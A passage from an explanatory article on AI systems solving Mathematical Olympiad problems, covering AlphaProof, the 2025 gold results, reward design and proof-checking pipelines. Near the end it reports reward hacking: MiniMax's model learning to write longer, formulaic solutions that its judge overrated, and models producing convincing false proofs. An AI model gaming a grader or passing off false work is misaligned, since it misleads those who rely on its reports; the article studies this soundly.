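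These figures do not isolate the effect of test-time training, because the budget also grows a hundredfold between the second row and the third. The proper comparison would be an ordinary tree search with 50 TPU-days. Results on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, give a hint of the effect. In linear algebra, increasing search from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours raised the solve rate only from 16.5% to 16.7%, so search alone had apparently stalled. Test-time training on variants then raised the rate to 27.8% at 50 TPU-days and 38.9% at 500. In geometry, however, the rate fell from 39.5% to 30.0% when test-time training was introduced, so the benefit isn't uniform.

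One of the Lean experts who helped the team also pointed out in Wieser's thread that even people find combinatorics problems and their solutions very hard to formalize in Lean. But in this test somebody had already written the formal statements, so the difficulty must lie in finding the proofs, or in training that contained too few similar proofs. Wieser added that simulating a game can suggest a good strategy, but proves nothing unless the program covers every possible play by the opponent.

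### Four problems in 2024

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, two in algebra and one in number theory. Problem 6 was the hardest, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it fully. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, bringing the combined score to 28 of 42 points, one point below gold. The systems scored no points on the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

A single point on either problem would have been enough for gold. Students often earn a point for a useful lemma or part of an argument. A formal prover that fails to prove its goal may still have proved such lemmas, but someone would have to find them among the failed branches and decide that they count as progress.

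After people had translated the problems by hand, one solution took minutes and the others took up to three days. Students have nine hours in all. Google DeepMind (2025) later gave the computing time as two to three days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted the use of Lean, asked in Wieser's thread whether a system that spends three days on one problem can claim a silver medal. He argued that the students would also have solved many more problems with that much time. Wieser replied that a medallist also has to be human and under twenty.

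The time limit matters less for judging what the method can solve at all, but it matters a good deal for comparing the efficiency of AlphaProof's search with a student's. The student is far more efficient. Five teenagers did in an afternoon what took AlphaProof several weeks of training, followed by additional training on each hard problem using millions of variants.

### Who guessed the answers

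In four of the six problems, contestants had to find an answer, such as all pairs (a, b) with a given property, and prove it correct. Lean needs a definite statement, so the answer must be included before the proof can start. Google DeepMind's published formal version of Problem 6 includes the answer, 2, and a reader could easily conclude that people had supplied it.

Wieser confirmed in 2024 that AlphaProof had received the problem statements with a blank in place of the answer. According to the 2025 AlphaProof article, as quoted by a reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers for each problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

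Disproof makes a long list of guesses manageable. For Problem 2, a candidate might be "all pairs with a = b". The pair (2, 2) rules it out, because both numbers are then 2ⁿ + 2 and their greatest common divisor keeps growing. AlphaProof can drop this candidate after a short proof and work on the others. Half of its training attempts were attempts at such disproofs.

A language model proposed candidate answers by writing programs and guessing, and the correct answer was among the candidates for all four problems. AlphaProof still couldn't prove the answer to Problem 5. On the problems it did solve, the tree search proved the answers correct, but part of the discovery came from the language model that proposed them.

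### The proof of Problem 2

A human solution to Problem 2 uses the number ab + 1. This number shares no factor with a or b except 1, so by Euler's theorem there is a positive exponent m such that aᵐ and bᵐ both leave remainder 1 when divided by ab + 1.

First, take a large n that is one less than a multiple of m. Multiplying aⁿ + b by a gives aⁿ⁺¹ + ab, which has the same remainder as 1 + ab when divided by ab + 1, namely 0. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b, and for the same reason it divides bⁿ + a. If the greatest common divisor eventually stays at g, then ab + 1 must divide g.

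Second, take a large n that is a multiple of m. Then aⁿ + b has the same remainder as b + 1 when divided by ab + 1, and bⁿ + a has the same remainder as a + 1. Since ab + 1 divides g, it must divide both b + 1 and a + 1. It therefore can't be larger than either, so a = b = 1.

If a = 2 and b = 3, for example, then ab + 1 is 7 and m is 6. For n = 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, which are both divisible by 7. For n = 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is divisible by 7.

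AlphaProof's proof uses the same idea in the opposite order. It first shows that a = b = 1 would follow if ab + 1 divided g, then proves that ab + 1 does divide g. A textbook would normally prove the divisibility before using it. The reversed order is natural for a search that starts from the goal, and mathematicians also work this way when they ask what they would need to know to finish. Lean's `suffices` tactic supports it by stating an intermediate claim and requiring proofs that the claim implies the goal and that it is true. Jireh Loreaux, a reader in Wieser's 2024 thread, noticed how often AlphaProof used this tactic.

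The proof follows a recognizable strategy of picking an auxiliary number that the problem doesn't mention, showing that a divisibility fact about it would settle the problem, and then proving that fact. The problem was new, which makes this better evidence than the 2020 inequality. However, Wieser's colleagues, not AlphaProof, added the comments that explain the published proofs, because the Lean code was hard to follow.

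The code also contains steps that no mathematician would take. Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert, found that the proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The base case contains all of the real work, and the induction step is trivial. Another participant compared this to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's earlier Go program, which would play pointless moves once it was sure to win. The rule for subgoals may partly explain this. The useless induction creates a second subgoal, but that subgoal closes immediately and only the longest branch counts, so the induction adds about one step.

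A finished proof includes only the successful branches of the search, so it doesn't show whether AlphaProof tried ab + 1 among its first ideas or only after days of training on variants.

Problem 6 gives a less flattering picture. As Chen (2024) states it in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, it concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of two equations holds:

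f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take. The function f(x) = x gives only the value 0. If f(x) is instead x rounded down, minus the remaining fraction, the sum is 0 for whole numbers and −2 for all others, so two values are possible. The hard part is proving that a third is impossible.

People usually begin by proving general properties of f, such as that it never takes the same value twice, and build on those. AlphaProof's proof appears to establish no general properties of f. It repeatedly substitutes particular values into the two equations and closes the cases that each "or" creates one by one. Lean is very good at keeping track of such cases, and AlphaProof's value estimate lets the search handle them with little computation as long as each one is short. A student could hardly work this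 way in the time allowed.

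## The 2025 gold results of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 of 42 points at that year's Olympiad, the cutoff for gold. Both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and earned no points on Problem 6. They worked from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in prose, within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours. A year earlier, AlphaProof needed problems translated by hand and took up to three days for a single proof.

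Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher than the models, and five of those had full marks. Models publicly available at the time did much worse. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, cites tests by the evaluation project MathArena in which Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points and no other model averaged more than 7.

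### The dispute over grading

OpenAI hired former IMO medallists from outside the company. Three of them graded each proof independently, and a score became final only when all three agreed. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the contest's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria they used for students.

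OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, before the IMO celebrations had ended, while Google DeepMind waited until 21 July. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a post that Willison quotes that the company waited because the IMO Board had asked AI companies to hold back until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their recognition. Marcus reports that many mathematicians resented OpenAI's conduct. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance.

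The grading is a weaker ground for complaint than the conditions under which the systems ran, because both companies released their proofs and anyone can check them. One reader in the discussion under *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* went through both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 spent a lot of time going in circles. Tao's objection is about the conditions, which the IMO could not validate, as Dolinar said. Google DeepMind therefore has better evidence than OpenAI for its marks, but hardly better evidence for how its system earned them.

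### How a reward changes a chain of thought

Both companies credit reinforcement learning for much of their progress. OpenAI has not disclosed its algorithm. Group-relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, shows how a reward for the finished answer can change the reasoning a model writes before it.

The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt earns a reward. The method subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result, called the normalized advantage, replaces the term R − b in the basic formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0:

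- The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
- Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each failure gets an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

In the simplest version, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains a false start, training reinforces it as strongly as the decisive step. Training can separate useful habits from incidental ones only over many attempts. Suppose six of the 16 attempts test a claim on small cases before trying to prove it, and three of them succeed, while only one of the other ten does. The average advantage is +0.58 for attempts with the test and −0.35 for those without it, so training will make such tests more common. It would also make a turn of phrase more common if the phrase happened to accompany success.

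The problem's difficulty also matters. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage rises to +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Like AlphaProof, a language model has to practise on problems it sometimes solves.

The calculation is valid only if someone can tell a success from a failure. That is easy for the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Olympiad proofs run to several pages, and Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says that experts take hours to grade them. Checking only the final answer would be faster, but many Olympiad answers are easy to guess. For example, the answer to Problem 1 in 2025 is "0, 1 or 3", and a model could guess it and be rewarded even if its proof was wrong.

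Another option is to have a language model judge the proofs, but its errors matter most on hard problems, where few attempts are correct. If one attempt in 100 is correct, and the judge accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about five wrong proofs for each correct one. About five-sixths of the reward would then go to wrong proofs, so the model would mostly learn to write convincing errors.

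### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI claims that it found a better way to train models on tasks like these. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei says that early progress on hard-to-verify tasks made the team optimistic. The core team of Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu had begun to put the ideas together about six months earlier, and the final push took a couple of months. Some colleagues were sceptical, and one told Brown two months before the contest that he would take two-to-one odds against gold.

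The team describes the methods as general-purpose. Brown had worked on systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, each of which took years to build and could play only one game, and he did not want to build another like them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for almost ten hours. Tworek's account supports the claim that the training system was general, but it doesn't show how much Olympiad mathematics was in the training data.

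The model also did far more computation per problem than its predecessors. Brown said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, worked for seconds and this one for hours. Hsu says in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the extra time brought surprising gains. The system had no tools, but it did more than write one long chain of thought. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had also scaled up parallel computation, which had "a multi-agent component", but that he probably couldn't go into the exact techniques.

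The team watched the chains of thought as the model wrote them. Brown, who could not follow the mathematics, judged progress by the wording. The model often wrote "good" when it seemed confident and added question marks when it did not, and Hsu recalls many lines like "seems hard" on Problem 6. Such remarks resemble the value estimates in AlphaProof's search, but they would serve the same purpose only if they affected what the model did next, for example by making it drop an approach after writing "seems hard". The team's anecdotes don't show whether this happened, and OpenAI released the final proofs without the chains of thought.

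### The same step in two styles

The proofs of Problem 3 are useful for comparison because both systems took much the same route. The problem concerns functions f that turn positive integers into positive integers. It calls such a function "bonza" if, for all a and b, f(a) divides

bᵃ − f(b)^f(a).

Contestants had to find the smallest number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function and every n. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, gives a solution that goes roughly like this:

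1. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ.
2. Either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. In the second case, f(n) is always a power of 2.
4. Setting b = 5 shows that f(n) divides 5ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides this number is four times the largest one that divides n, so f(n) ≤ 4n.
5. A function with f(4) = 16, f(n) = 2 for other even numbers and f(n) = 1 for odd numbers is bonza and reaches the limit. The answer is c = 4.

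Step 3 is a proof by contradiction. Suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r also divides n. Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n), and therefore r, divides rⁿ − 1. But r also divides rⁿ, so it would have to divide 1.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) quotes OpenAI's version of this step. It begins with the aim, "First, show no odd prime can divide any value", and cites the fact from step 1 as "Obs O". The contradiction is written as "r^n divisible by r, difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot." The result is then restated, marked with two asterisks so that later steps can cite it. Articles and verbs are missing, but the logic is complete. The passage also specifies which case it covers, a detail that a careless proof might omit.

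Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) gives the same argument in full sentences, within a proof divided into parts, lemmas and cases. Its version of step 2 is more elementary than Chen's, which relies on a theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. Here, an "active" prime is one for which f has a value above 1. The proof first shows that if only finitely many primes are active, every other prime must leave remainder 1 when divided by their product M. If M is greater than 2, any prime factor of M − 1 gives a contradiction. It shares no factor with M, so it isn't active, but it is too small to leave remainder 1. For example, if 3 and 5 were the only active primes, M would be 15, and 7 would have to leave remainder 1 on division by 15. So if the set of active primes is finite, it must either be empty or contain only 2.

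People have explained the odd style of OpenAI's proofs in several ways. Marcus compares it to an inexperienced speaker muttering reassurances to himself, and takes it as a sign that the system is not a standard language model. Epoch AI finds it closer to a raw chain of thought than to a final answer, but doubts that this matters much. Wei calls the style "a little atrocious" and says that the team put less effort into readability. The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs but posted the originals. Wei's explanation seems sufficient, because training that rewards only correctness does nothing to discourage terse writing.

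The proofs of Problem 2, a geometry problem, also differ in substance. OpenAI's model turned the whole problem into algebra and, by Marcus's count, needed more than 300 lines. Google DeepMind's proof adds a point V that the problem doesn't mention, placed so that it forms a parallelogram with three of the given points. The proof calculates several distances from V and shows only in the last step that V is the point where the required line touches the circle. A language model thus found the kind of auxiliary construction that AlphaGeometry needs to run its deduction engine repeatedly to find. As with AlphaProof's use of ab + 1, the finished proof doesn't show how many other ideas the system tried first.

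In Problem 1, n lines have to cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side, and contestants had to find every possible number of sunny lines. Chen's key observation is that for n ≥ 4, one line must run along a side. The triangle has 3(n − 1) points on its edge, and a line that doesn't run along a side covers at most two of them, so n such lines can cover the edge only if 2n ≥ 3(n − 1), which means n ≤ 3. Removing the line along the side and the points on it leaves the same problem for n − 1, and repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3.

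Epoch AI notes that both systems needed paragraphs of algebra to justify the reduction, which Chen covers in one sentence, and suspects that the systems lack the spatial intuition that makes it obvious to people. The reader who had checked three of the answers saw it differently, finding OpenAI's solution very human and Google DeepMind's less intuitive but neater. Google DeepMind's was so neat that the reader suspected its training data had included an equivalent problem, which nobody outside the company can check.

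### Parallel lines of thought in Deep Think

Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode for hard problems that the company had introduced in May 2025. Luong and Lockhart write that it explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering, instead of following a single chain of thought. They call this parallel thinking.

Combining solutions can achieve more than choosing the best of several finished ones. In Problem 3, one line of thought might prove that f(n) ≤ 4n without finding a function that reaches the limit. Another might come across the function with f(4) = 16 but fail to prove that nothing exceeds it. Neither would earn full marks alone, whereas a system that can read both has a complete proof. (This is an illustration, because Google DeepMind has not released the separate lines.)

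Working in parallel also lets a system do far more work than a student within the same time limit. If it runs 100 lines of thought at once for four and a half hours, it does 450 hours of work. The limit still rules out a method like AlphaProof's training on variants, which took days.

Google DeepMind prepared this version for the contest in three other ways. It trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and it added to the model's instructions general hints on approaching IMO problems. The result may not have depended on these aids. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, company researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without the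 IMO-specific material reached the same score. He gave no details of that run, and a difference between the two systems would be hard to detect from five solved problems.

The tests Google DeepMind used during development provide more informative figures. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 30 Olympiad-level proof problems, arranged as five complete contests. Human experts graded the answers from zero to seven. The table gives the share of available points that three versions of Gemini earned.

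| Version | All 30 problems | 18 new problems | 6 altered from IMO 2024 | 6 from the 2025 USA Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 15.9% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 31.7% | 40.5% | 52.4% |
| Deep Think, contest version | 65.7% | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% |

The contest version's overall rate corresponds to about 27.6 points out of 42, below the gold cutoff in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The test may be harder than a typical Olympiad, but the figure suggests that the 35 points scored in 2025 depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI argues the same from difficulty ratings, which put only Problem 6 in the hard range. On a separate test of 400 short-answer problems, the contest version was weakest in combinatorics, at 69%, compared with 88% in geometry.

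Luong and colleagues also built an automatic proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It receives a reference solution and grading guidelines along with the proof, and its marks correlate well with those of human experts. They still relied on people for their main results because they did not consider such graders a full substitute. They had used human marks to compare many internal models on the 30 problems, so the company was already selecting models by outcome during development.

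### Problem 6

In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid of squares so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can be any size but cannot overlap.

The correct answer is 2,112 tiles. The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered and uses 2,024 + 2,024 = 4,048 tiles, because every row except the last needs a strip to the right of its uncovered square and every row except the first needs one to the left.

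A 4 × 4 grid shows how to do better. The diagonal arrangement would need six tiles, but this one needs only five. Each letter marks a tile and each dot an uncovered square:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The uncovered squares wind around a large square tile in the middle. The same pattern works on the full grid because 2025 is 45². It uses 44² = 1,936 square tiles of size 45 × 45 and 4 × 44 = 176 smaller tiles along the edges, for a total of 2,112.

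Proving that no arrangement does better requires another idea. If, reading from left to right, the longest steadily rising chain of uncovered squares has u squares and the longest steadily falling chain has d, an n × n grid needs at least n + u + d − 3 tiles. When the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal, one chain contains all 2,025 of them and the other just one, which gives 4,048 again. A good arrangement has to keep both chains short, but a theorem by Paul Erdős and George Szekeres shows that the product of u and d is always at least n. With n = 2,025, the smallest possible sum of u and d is 45 + 45 = 90, so the grid needs at least 2,025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112 tiles.

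The systems apparently missed the first of these ideas, which was to give up the diagonal and break up the long chains in both directions. Neither company has published its system's attempts, but Epoch AI infers from the absence of partial credit that no language model found even the right number. The smallest cases would have been misleading, because Chen's general formula, n + 2√n − 3 rounded up, gives the same 0, 2 and 4 tiles as the diagonal for grids of size 1, 2 and 3. The two first differ at size 4, so a model that stopped testing at size 3 would have found support for the wrong answer.

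Students found the problem nearly as hard. Only six of the 630 earned full marks on it, and another 55 earned between one and five points. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he could not have solved it even with months of work and a big hint. He thinks models do well on problems that need many small steps, while combinatorics more often needs a leap of insight.

OpenAI used a lot of computation on Problem 6, and the model returned "No answer". The team regards this as progress because earlier models tended to produce a convincing false proof that a mathematician then had to check for the mistake. Wei describes the model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know as an early sign that the research was working. Brown says that, outside the contest, a Stanford mathematician had sent him the same problem after each new reasoning model. This model couldn't solve it either, but it was the first to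 acknowledge that.

Brown claims only that the model admits failure "at least more frequently". One contest problem and one anecdote are not enough to show how often it still submits a false proof or gives up on a problem it could have solved. A reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for everything else would not teach a model to give up, because a false proof would score no lower than no answer. If "No answer" earned 0.1, giving up would score higher on average than guessing whenever the chance of success fell below 10%. OpenAI has not said whether it trained the model with a reward like this or whether another part of the system rejected the attempts. The contest's marking scheme doesn't reward giving up either, since a student loses no points by handing in partial work.

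### What the companies left out

Neither company's 2025 account gives the model's size, the training data, the reward or the cost per problem. The most serious omission for the question of planning is the amount of sampling and selection. Outsiders don't know how many attempts either system made at each problem, whether one attempt could draw on another, when the system dropped an attempt, or how the submitted proof was chosen.

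The number of attempts behind each proof could change how the results should be interpreted. Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of proving a problem in one attempt. Among 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If a reliable judge picked out the correct proof, the system would look almost infallible, although each attempt involved little planning. The submitted proof would not distinguish this system from a model that succeeded in most of its single attempts. Epoch AI reports that MathArena significantly raised public models' scores by having each model write 32 solutions and judge them itself in a knockout tournament. Others soon published pipelines that used ordinary models to generate and check proofs.

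The timing of the selection also matters. "Parallel thinking" and "a multi-agent component" could mean that a system chooses among finished proofs, or that it drops half-finished attempts that look unlikely to succeed. Only dropping half-finished attempts requires prediction. To tell which a system does, an outsider would need the success rate of single attempts, a record of the dropped attempts, and a run with selection switched off.

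## Open systems that generate, check and revise written proofs

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish how their 2025 systems chose the proofs they submitted. Other groups have since published complete methods for finding proofs written in prose. A language model writes many full proofs, a language model (often the same one) looks for errors in them, and the next attempt uses its criticism. Judging the proofs is the difficult part, since no program like Lean can guarantee that a prose proof is correct.

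### A loop around public models

The first such system to report gold-level results on the 2025 problems appeared in the same month as the contest and needed no training at all. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used only prompts to existing models, first Gemini 2.5 Pro and later also Grok-4 and GPT-5. The procedure has six steps:

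1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour above reaching an answer and tell it to report partial results if it can't finish.
2. It reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as a verifier and writes a bug report.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution, and the process returns to step 3.
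6. The program accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious errors.

Revising a proof over several queries helps partly because each query gives the model a new budget of thinking tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 per query, which Huang and Yang considered too few for a typical Olympiad problem. First drafts almost always used up this budget and were poor.

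The bug report separates critical errors from gaps in justification. Concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D is a critical error (5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 < 4 − 0). Swapping a limit and an integral without justifying it is a gap, because the step may well be valid. When the verifier finds a gap, it treats the step as valid and checks the rest of the proof.

By Huang and Yang's own assessment, the pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of the three models. The same models had earned between 21% and 38% of the points when the evaluation project MathArena let them pick the best of 32 solutions. These results are hard to compare because Huang and Yang don't report how many times they ran the pipeline. Their first version also included hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. The pipeline later solved both without hints, but with more computation.

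MathArena's test of the pipeline is better evidence. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code was released. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd.

The pipeline did not solve Problem 6 with any of the three models. Gemini answered 4,048 tiles, the number used in the diagonal arrangement. In its proof that fewer are impossible, it assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. Tile C in the 4 × 4 arrangement shown earlier is a counterexample, because it lies to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third.

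### Rewarding a model for admitting errors

Huang and Yang had the impression their verifier rarely missed critical errors, but they did not measure this. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to find errors in proofs. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tends to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily finds flaws.

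They started with the verifier. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earns a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|.

This scheme gives the verifier the full reward for correctly scoring a proof 0, even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the listed errors are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier doesn't look for errors that the verifier missed, so the verifier loses reward for missing them only if its score differs from the expert's.

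The proof generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. As long as it keeps to the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 R(proof) + 0.24 R(assessment).

The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is the accuracy of the generator's own score, calculated as above, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. If that rating is perfect, the rewards are as follows.

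| Proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| wrong | 0 | 0.24 |
| wrong | 1 | 0.00 |

If a proof has probability p of being correct, claiming success has an expected reward of p, and admitting failure has an expected reward of 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). Claiming success has the higher expected reward only if p is above one half. A reward like this would encourage a model to admit failure, as OpenAI's did on Problem 6.

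As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues partly automated the labelling by running many analyses of each proof and having the meta-verifier check the reported errors. A proof counted as correct if no analysis found a confirmed error. This procedure replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, though a flawed proof would be labelled correct if every analysis missed the error.

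For hard problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In every round it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses from its checks, preferably ones that found a flaw, and writes a revision for each of the 512 pairs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Mathematical experts who graded the results unofficially for the team credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

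Training against a weaker judge can reward poor proofs. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes an earlier model that the Chinese company trained against a single judge with a marking scheme. An independent scorer found that the share of solutions with high training scores but little merit rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. Solutions grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and the share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. The model had learned to write in the style that the judge scored highly. A judge's error rate can therefore rise during training, as the generator is steered towards errors that the judge misses. For its next model, MiniMax converted all solutions to a uniform format before judging and used the lowest score from several judges.

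### Nemotron at the 2026 Olympiad

The best-documented system that writes proofs in prose and has an official score comes from the chip company NVIDIA. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system entered the 2026 contest, where the official graders marked its proofs. The system used no formal prover, tools or internet access.

The system uses three saved versions, or checkpoints, of the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra. One is the base version that NVIDIA had already released. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint was trained further on 414,890 worked examples, more than half of them assessments of proofs. The reinforcement learning (RL) checkpoint was trained on 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts. Its reward is based on DeepSeek's but omits the self-assessment.

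For each problem, the search goes like this:

1. Each checkpoint writes 16 proofs for each of eight prompts, which makes 3 × 8 × 16 = 384 first attempts. The prompts encourage different approaches, such as proving small lemmas first, comparing three routes, or trying to break one's own argument with a counterexample.
2. The SFT and RL checkpoints each judge every proof eight times. Each of the 16 judgments consists of a critique and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
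3. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are 1.
4. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, each with up to eight critiques. Every checkpoint writes four revisions of each, for a total of 16 × 3 × 4 = 192.
5. The revisions join the earlier proofs in a common pool, and the system judges them in the same way. The search runs for at most eight rounds, including the first.

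A single problem can thus lead to 384 + 7 × 192 = 1,728 proofs and almost 28,000 judgments. Finally, all three checkpoints grade up to three finalists on the contest's scale from zero to seven, with 48 grades for each. The system submits the finalist with the highest average, or the highest-ranked proof if none has passed.

The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff.

| Problem | Points | Round of submitted proof | Tokens until found | GPU-hours until found |
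|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 479 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 241 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 43 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 77 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 613 |
| Total | 30 | | 707 million | 1,464 |

The full run used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours, or roughly 530 GPUs running throughout both sessions. The total was so high because the system finishes any round it starts. Problem 1 used 218 million tokens in all, although the system had the submitted proof after 5.57 million. On Problems 3 and 6, the search continued until the time limit, so apparently no proof of either passed all 16 judgments.

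All six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes of the start of their sessions, and none improved in the remaining hours. Moshkov and colleagues let the search on Problem 6 continue after the contest. In the eighth round, after almost eight and a half hours, it produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points. This took another 890 GPU-hours. More time did not help on Problem 3.

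### Errors that the judges share

When time ran out, the system's own scores put its total at about 32 points. Moshkov and colleagues later had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the proofs as a jury. They used the lowest of the three grades, after a second round of grading if the first grades were far apart, and the total was again about 32. The official score was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both the system and the jury gave too much credit. Using judges from different companies did not correct these errors, evidently because the judges shared them.

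Moshkov and colleagues also tested different acceptance rules on 300 proofs, many of them close to correct, from a development set of 30 problems. They counted a proof as correct if the jury gave it seven points.

| Judges | Full scores needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
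| RL and SFT (contest rule) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The contest rule rejects four out of five correct proofs, but this does limited harm because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or still submit it at the end. Accepting a proof ends the search, so if the proof is wrong, the system loses its chance to find a better one.

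Even so, the rule accepted a proof that the jury gave zero points. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry, and a counterexample refutes its answer. All 16 judgments gave it full marks, as did eight more from the base checkpoint. If each judgment independently had an even chance of missing the error, all 24 would miss it about once in 17 million cases. Repeating a judgment helps with random slips, but not with an error the model consistently misses. The 1.1% may also be too low, since it relies on the same jury that overrated two of the contest proofs.

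Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used expert graders as the standard instead. They planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The experts reached 0.76 with each other. The best model reached 0.53 without a reference solution, and every model stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. In a comparison of four models given both, three gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, and the fourth gave 0.6 too few.

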